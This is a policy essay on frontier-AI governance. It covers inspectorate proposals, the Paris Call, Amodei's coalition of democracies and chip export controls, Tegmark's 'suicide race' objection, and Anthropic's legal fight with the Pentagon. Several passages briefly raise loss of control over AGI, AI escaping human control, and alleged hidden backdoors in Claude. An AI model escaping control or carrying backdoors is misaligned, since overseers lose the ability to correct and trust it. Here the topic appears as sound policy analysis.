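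The IAEA also cannot compel a state to accept inspections. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The IAEA had reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons. The Council would be even weaker over AI, because the United States and China can each veto resolutions against themselves.

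Inspectors who can't compel anyone may still give useful warning. After North Korea expelled its inspectors, other governments had almost four years to negotiate or apply pressure before its first nuclear test. In the training run example, a developer that shut out AI inspectors on the first day would have its model 100 days later. Other states would need to have agreed on a response in advance and be ready to carry it out within weeks.

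### From 2023 to New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" for international coordination, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He especially wanted it to be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. This is sensible because a training run can finish quickly.

By then he thought superintelligence was much closer. He said early versions might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he allowed that he might be wrong. His plan for an inspectorate had meanwhile become vaguer. In 2023 he and his co-authors had listed the authority's powers and said which projects it would cover. In New Delhi he gave the idea part of one sentence, without naming a threshold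 or saying whether the body could restrict anything, although he did say that the world urgently needed regulation and safeguards.

His emphasis had also moved towards the danger of concentrated power. He told the audience that centralising the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He said that sharing control would mean some things went wrong, but he preferred this to the risk of permanent totalitarian control. This view fits poorly with the 2023 suggestion that governments might merge the leading efforts into one project, although many countries could in principle share control of it. It fits better with an inspectorate, provided that the inspectorate doesn't become a way for one government to control everybody else's AI.

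In July 2024 Altman argued for a US-led coalition. By May 2025 he had changed his mind about national licensing, and he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

He explained part of the shift at an event in April 2026. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he said early work on AI safety had assumed that there would be very few AIs and that the world would be fine as long as they did the right thing. He now expected a great many, including open-source models good enough at coding to find security flaws. One company's precautions would no longer be enough, so society would also need better defences, such as software that AI had helped to secure and systems for detecting new pathogens. This is a good reason to doubt that inspection alone will work, but not a reason to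 give up inspecting the most capable models. Altman said developers still had to make their own systems safe, and he thought staying at the frontier would give defenders a head start.

### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

OpenAI held that event to discuss *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page policy paper it had published the same day, 6 April. The proposals ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that such fundamental changes to society would not happen by themselves. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He meant that a company can seem responsible by proposing enormous reforms that nobody is about to enact, while facing few rules in the meantime. He thought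 OpenAI would do better to use the industry's lobbying skills and political money to advance such an agenda.

The more telling criticism concerns political donations. Goldman reports that Brockman, who co-wrote the 2023 call for an international authority, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that backs policies friendly to the AI industry. The group had lobbied against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy organisation, pointed out that OpenAI's paper endorsed the kind of policy that the group was attacking politicians for promoting. Calvin otherwise considered the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

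Altman's remarks at the event are the closest OpenAI has come to a reply. He described the proposals as early ideas meant to start a discussion, and said that leaders and the public make better decisions when they have more time to debate ideas. This is a fair defence of publishing a vague paper, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's president was paying for campaigns against people who had written more specific rules.

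Leicht was writing mainly about economic policy, so his charge doesn't apply directly to the inspectorate. But calling for an IAEA raises a similar worry, because an international agency is a long way off and a company can support one for years without having to submit to it. The stages in the 2023 post are a fairer test of OpenAI's sincerity, because companies could take the first voluntary steps at once and support national laws without waiting for a treaty.

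### What governments have agreed to so far

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026, is the closest any group of governments has come to Altman's idea. It asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It also called for mandatory testing before deployment, by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was on the published list. The proposed institution would also be weaker than the one Altman described in 2023, because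 it would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, whereas his could restrict the model's deployment.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Companies signed this one alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first official list, named six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11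 AI leaders.

Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, all took part by video. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google's absence from the signatories is striking because Hassabis has been asking for minimum international standards for years.

The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves companies much room to decide that an evaluation is inappropriate. Governments and companies also committed to common evaluation methods and to sharing information about serious incidents. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management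 as areas that urgently need results, and the Dutch text adds verification, but neither names anyone to carry it out. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. The Paris Call belongs to the voluntary stage described in the 2023 post.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants to go further. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, he called on member states to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks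 On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He urged them to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

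Guterres asked for some kind of oversight, but he did not propose an agency with the right to enter data centres. The UN's existing AI bodies don't have that right either. They are a scientific panel of 40 experts, which resembles the climate-style panel Hassabis suggested in 2023, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at that meeting had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Such wide participation gives the UN a good claim to speak for the world, but no power over the few companies that matter most.

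Two speakers in Barbados suggested using commercial pressure instead. Macron, in a video message, argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, wanted the purchase of a model to be conditional on the right to cut it off in an emergency. Measures like these avoid Security Council vetoes and could work on a company that wants foreign customers, especially if large markets adopt them together. They would have little effect on a government building AI for its own use.

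Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to press for the framework. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

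## A lead for democracies: Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei would start with democracies that already trust one another. He wants them to share the chips and machinery that advanced AI requires, keep them from China and other adversaries, and use the resulting lead to set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. Other states could join when they met the members' standards, and private companies would go on building the models. By contrast, an inspectorate like the one Altman described in 2023 can do little unless both the United States and China let it in.

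### Four texts, 2024 to 2026

Amodei first set out the idea in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and better surveillance and propaganda are especially useful to autocrats. He therefore wanted democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

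In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second, ahead of autocracies that only host large data centres and of AI companies such as Anthropic. He thought democracies needed AI to defend themselves but should never use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

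Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, focuses more on American policy. It describes two scenarios for that year, both with transformative AI already in use. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules. In the other, the United States has done little, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China is winning customers abroad with systems that are cheaper and good enough.

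In June, Amodei used the last part of *Policy on the AI Exponential* to develop the strategy into an outline of an alliance with common safety rules, mutual defence and terms of entry. He stressed that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he called again on 27 July for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

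### From shared chips to a worldwide membership

The plan begins with the companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that together produce the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Coalition members would trade these freely among themselves and apply the same export controls to adversaries, since otherwise a Dutch or Japanese firm could sell China what American firms are barred from selling it. Amodei called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step, and wanted allied democracies to consider similar measures.

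Members would then turn their lead into military and economic strength. Amodei wants them to have enough AI-run cyberdefences, drones and classified computing capacity between them to protect one another. In 2024 he called military superiority the stick and a share in AI's benefits the carrot. By June 2026 he was more specific about the benefits, suggesting, for example, that members could harmonise their rules for approving medicines so that drugs designed with AI's help reached patients sooner. Members would also coordinate their AI safety tests, which he would like each country to run through something like an aviation regulator.

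As the benefits grew, countries would lose more by staying out. Amodei expects like-minded democracies to join first, followed by less aligned countries that are willing to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Ideally the whole world would join. He hoped in 2024 that even the worst adversaries would eventually decide they were better off if they stopped competing and took the benefits. If they never did, the coalition would at least be well placed to contain them.

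Amodei compared this bargain to Atoms for Peace, a US programme begun in 1953 that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The programme helped create the IAEA, but it also spread nuclear skills and materials. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. An AI coalition could avoid some of this spread by letting new members use its models over the internet while the leading members kept the weights. But the new members would then have the benefits only as long as the leading members allowed, which makes the offer less attractive.

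The coalition's initial membership is also unclear. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a similar strategy of keeping the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. It expected the club to include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The club would exclude Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and India. India is the world's most populous democracy, so a club of close American allies would differ considerably from a club of democracies. India would seem to qualify under Amodei's principles, but his wish to lock down the supply chain might be a reason to exclude it.

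Amodei does not say who would decide whether a member had broken the rules. He wrote in January that the safeguards against turning military and intelligence powers on the public were already eroding in some democracies. The other members could cut off chips to a small country that built a surveillance state, but they could hardly expel the United States for doing the same, because the coalition would have no lead without American companies.

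### RAND's entente and Altman's coalition

The strategy did not begin with Amodei, who noted in 2024 that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper laying out roughly the plan he was describing. The paper was from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. But RAND's researchers don't all agree. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticises the common view in national-security circles that the United States and China are sprinting towards a finish line. It predicts a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and states explicitly that this is not a strategy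 for winning the race.

Sam Altman had called for a US-led coalition less than three months before Amodei's essay appeared. He wrote in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, that either the United States and its allies would lead on AI or authoritarian states would, with "no third option". He wanted better protection for model weights and training data, many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international institutions to set norms. One suggestion was a fund that countries could draw on to build up their own computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". The fund would pay for an incentive much like Amodei's carrot.

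Altman was less strict about China. He asked for clarity about export controls without saying how tight they should be, and he wrote that the United States would have to engage with China and keep up a dialogue to set global norms. He still mentioned an IAEA for AI, but only as one possible model. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said that the democratic world needed "to win here". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone in Altman's article that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. This reading has some support, since Altman asked for a lot of infrastructure in the article and did not mention the licences he had recommended to the Senate 14 months earlier.

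### The case for withholding chips

Amodei thinks that refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools may be the most important single thing democracies can do. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it seemed to have trained very cheaply, and many people concluded that these export controls were pointless.

He answered this at the Council on Foreign Relations that March. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, he said, and DeepSeek fit that trend. But developers had been raising their spending about tenfold a year, because smarter models are worth more. Whoever has more chips can still build the better model, however cheap training becomes. He concluded that cheaper training makes the controls more important, because a billion dollars' worth of chips can now train a more capable model than before.

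Smuggling is a more practical objection. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the controls were never designed to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000, of several kinds. A million chips, he said, would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide. It is sensible to judge the controls by whether they prevent smuggling on that larger scale, but smugglers have become more ambitious. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At Amodei's rough prices, that alleged scheme alone would account for tens of thousands of chips.

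Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In early 2025 Amodei was less worried about this because a chip's owner can cut off a customer at once, though he noted that the customer would keep any model it had already trained. By May 2026 Anthropic wanted the government to block these rentals, citing a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in South-East Asian data centres.

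Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, argues that the controls send Chinese customers to Huawei and so help China build its own industry. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised this argument, Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. The case for the controls therefore depends a great deal on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes by 2030, delaying China for a few years could be worth a stronger Huawei later. If it comes in 2040, the United States will have given up sales and influence and may by then face a self-sufficient rival.

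Amodei also thinks chip controls can make AI safer. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and that going faster leaves less time to be careful. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. In January 2026 he made a similar argument, describing a "buffer" that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. People more often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down at all.

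The controls only create the time, though, and American companies racing one another might not use it. Amodei answers that one law can bind every company in a country, whereas no government has authority over both the United States and China. Congress has not passed such a law yet, and in his autumn 2026 essays on pacing, Amodei looks for ways to slow down that could begin without one.

### How much power AI would give a country

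The coalition is worth building only if leading in AI brings a great deal of power. Amodei expects powerful AI to be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic strength. He asks readers to imagine a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. But the drone engineers would still need factories, materials and time to test their designs. Amodei made much the same point in 2024, when he wrote that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what AI could do. A country with slightly worse AI but far more factories might therefore have the stronger army.

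Anthropic partly accepts this in its May paper. It calls model intelligence the most important front in the competition, but also lists domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. It worries that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, which is quite close to the marathon described in the RAND paper. It is reasonable to expect AI to become a major source of national power, but less clear that the country with the best model will dominate the others.

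Amodei also suggests a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. He gives no calculation for the three years. His best reason for thinking a short lead could be decisive is recursive self-improvement, which might let the leading country pull further ahead.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty, since a country that is losing can threaten to use them. Amodei replied in January that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that no single moment clearly called for a nuclear response. He admitted that these things might not be feasible, but thought the stakes were too high to assume so. This is a good argument for democracies not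 to fall behind, but it gives them much less reason to be confident that their own lead would let them contain a nuclear-armed China.

If a lead would be decisive, the country that was behind would have a strong motive to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate AI before it succeeded. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Such an advantage might do so once it existed, but the risk of an attack would be greatest while the United States was still building it.

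Amodei's other premise is that AI could make repression permanent. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, and AI could do much of their work without refusing. This is plausible, and the Chinese state already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications on a large scale in Xinjiang. The claim that such a system would last for ever is much more speculative. In 2024 Amodei himself hoped that AI would help dissidents to organise and get round censorship.

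A government can repress its citizens without the best models, since it can use two-year-old ones to read their messages. Amodei concedes that even if no power could conquer the others, each might go on repressing its own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The coalition's lead might prevent an autocracy from dominating other countries, but it would do less for the people already living under one. Withholding chips might help them a little more, because monitoring a billion people takes a lot of computing power.

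### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, replied to the entente strategy within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that if the West races to AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will probably lose control of it. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He objected especially to Amodei's phrase about scaling quickly.

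Tegmark would rather have countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and a company would have to show in numbers that its product was safe enough. He mentions jet engines, whose permitted failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. AGI could not pass such a test today, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to learn how to control it. The United States and China could later harmonise their standards and press everyone else to adopt them.

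Amodei shares some of this worry. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and he wants a lead partly to escape that situation. But he does not accept that loss of control is likely. In January he called it a real risk but argued that people who consider it inevitable usually mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He also doubts that China would stop. He told ChinaTalk that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country could change that, and he advised people who want a pause to make finding such evidence their main task.

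The disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to learn to control AGI. If developers need six more months than a close race would give them, Amodei's buffer might be enough. Tegmark is prepared to wait a couple of decades. If it takes that long, no proposed lead would be enough, and the coalition would reach AGI first without knowing how to control it. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer to the truth, which is a reason to take Tegmark's objection seriously.

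Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness. A country that regulates medicines strictly has no reason to fear that a neighbour with laxer rules will gain a military advantage, but with AGI it would, unless both governments had independently concluded that nobody could control the technology. Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark's position, and his September 2026 plan for pacing ends with global coordination.

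### How long a lead?

In 2024 Amodei asked for "a clear advantage", possibly a temporary one, but did not define it. Anthropic has since partly defined it by saying that it wants the best American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones. When it published the paper in May, the lead was at least several months.

Two of the figures that Amodei and Anthropic have used show roughly where such a lead could come from. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Suppose Chinese developers learn new training methods as quickly as American ones, and the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. They could match an American model once its cost had fallen to one-eleventh:

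ln 11 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

That is about 21 months, within Anthropic's range. But if costs fell tenfold a year, the same advantage in chips would give a lead of only about 12 months. China could shorten the lead further by concentrating its chips on one project or by distilling American models, while American companies could lengthen it by keeping their methods secret. Faster progress would also mean more happened in each month, so a shorter lead might still be large.

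Even a full 24-month lead is shorter than the three-year lead that Amodei described as potentially overwhelming, and using six months of it for safety would leave 18. The plan therefore depends on the lead continuing to grow. Anthropic expects it to, because a country with more computing power can run more experiments and find better training methods sooner. If Anthropic is wrong, the coalition might have to choose between using its lead for safety and keeping it for military advantage.

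### What Anthropic stands to gain

Chip controls would suit Anthropic's business because they hold back Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with Claude, and they may leave more chips for American buyers. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Tegmark declined to discuss whether self-interest lay behind the entente strategy, but said that tobacco and oil companies had also come up with creative arguments against regulation.

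That comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who is also asking for regulation of his own company. In January he named AI companies as a possible danger, while admitting that this was awkward for a chief executive to say. He also told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The last three US administrations, Republican and Democratic, have restricted chip sales to China, so people with no financial stake in Anthropic can find the argument persuasive too.

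The conflict of interest is clearest over distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks", as the company calls them, are illegal. Depending on its wording, such a law could protect Anthropic from American competitors as well as Chinese ones. Using the buffer, however, would cost the company money, since delaying a new Claude model by six months would mean six months without the income from it. Amodei proposed that delay in early 2025, but he has always wanted his American competitors to be subject to the same rules.

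## Partnership with the US national-security state

None of the international bodies that the three leaders have proposed exists yet. Private American companies build frontier models, and the US government buys them, tests them and sometimes restricts them. This arrangement grew out of procurement contracts, an executive order on cybersecurity and old export rules rather than from a plan to govern AGI, but it constrains OpenAI, Anthropic and Google far more than any international agreement between states.

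### What the companies supply

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those exclusions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it judges each project itself. Hassabis also called for an international CERN for AGI that month.

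In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement worth up to $200 million. In December it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to AI.

OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administration. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sam Altman announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring.

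The agreement nevertheless lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. To hold its red lines, OpenAI relies on existing laws and Pentagon policies, on running the models only in the cloud with its own safety software, and on keeping employees with security clearances involved. Critics pointed out that existing law permits a good deal of surveillance. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that he had rushed the deal.

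Anthropic's work with the agencies is at least as close. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the history as part of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

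Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

### Anthropic's two refusals

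In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

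Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If he is right about the law, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not protect Americans from that surveillance.

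The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander under attack may not have time to do that, and most military suppliers have no say in how the armed forces use their products.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

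Amodei refused on 26 February, while accepting that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

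The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, but the company told the court that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company could give up the contract fairly easily, but it could not easily give up every customer that also sells to the military.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chain risks.

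In the four-page memorandum that the government used as its justification, Michael warned of hidden backdoors and suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that the government did not trust the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but in her view it had acted illegally by also punishing Anthropic.

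The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

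The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from procurements under that second law. Lin's ruling stops the Pentagon from forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, and stops the agencies that joined in Trump's ban from enforcing it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. Retired military officers have filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as have employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity.

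Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic during its public quarrel with the Pentagon. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) soon began deploying it. According to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly embedded half a dozen engineers at the NSA by June to help with offensive cyber operations. Lin took this cooperation as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

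### The order of 2 June

Mythos also changed the administration's attitude to regulation. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release, and Goldstein reports that it could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system for examining such models before release.

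Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Hospitals, banks and utilities might then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to it.

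The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Since leading companies release new models every few months, even a month is a substantial delay. The limit covers only the time before trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

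This is a narrow system for governing AGI. The test covers hacking, and the order includes no equivalent test for biological weapons or for AI that escapes human control. The order also does not reach foreign developers. Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the resulting framework relies on voluntary submissions of closed models and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released. The framework therefore leaves out Kimi K3 and Qwen, advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

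### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it could not provide its most powerful public models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign persons. Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Goldstein reports that the department cited national-security concerns without defining them.

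The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans as well. A service open to the public can't easily check every user's nationality, and a company that guesses wrong under export law risks criminal penalties. The models became available again on 1 July.

Export law probably doesn't give the government this power. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out, a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

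On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to give everyone access. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. News came on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

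### Whether this is licensing

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI. Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that the administration has created a licensing system anyway. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published the piece in October.

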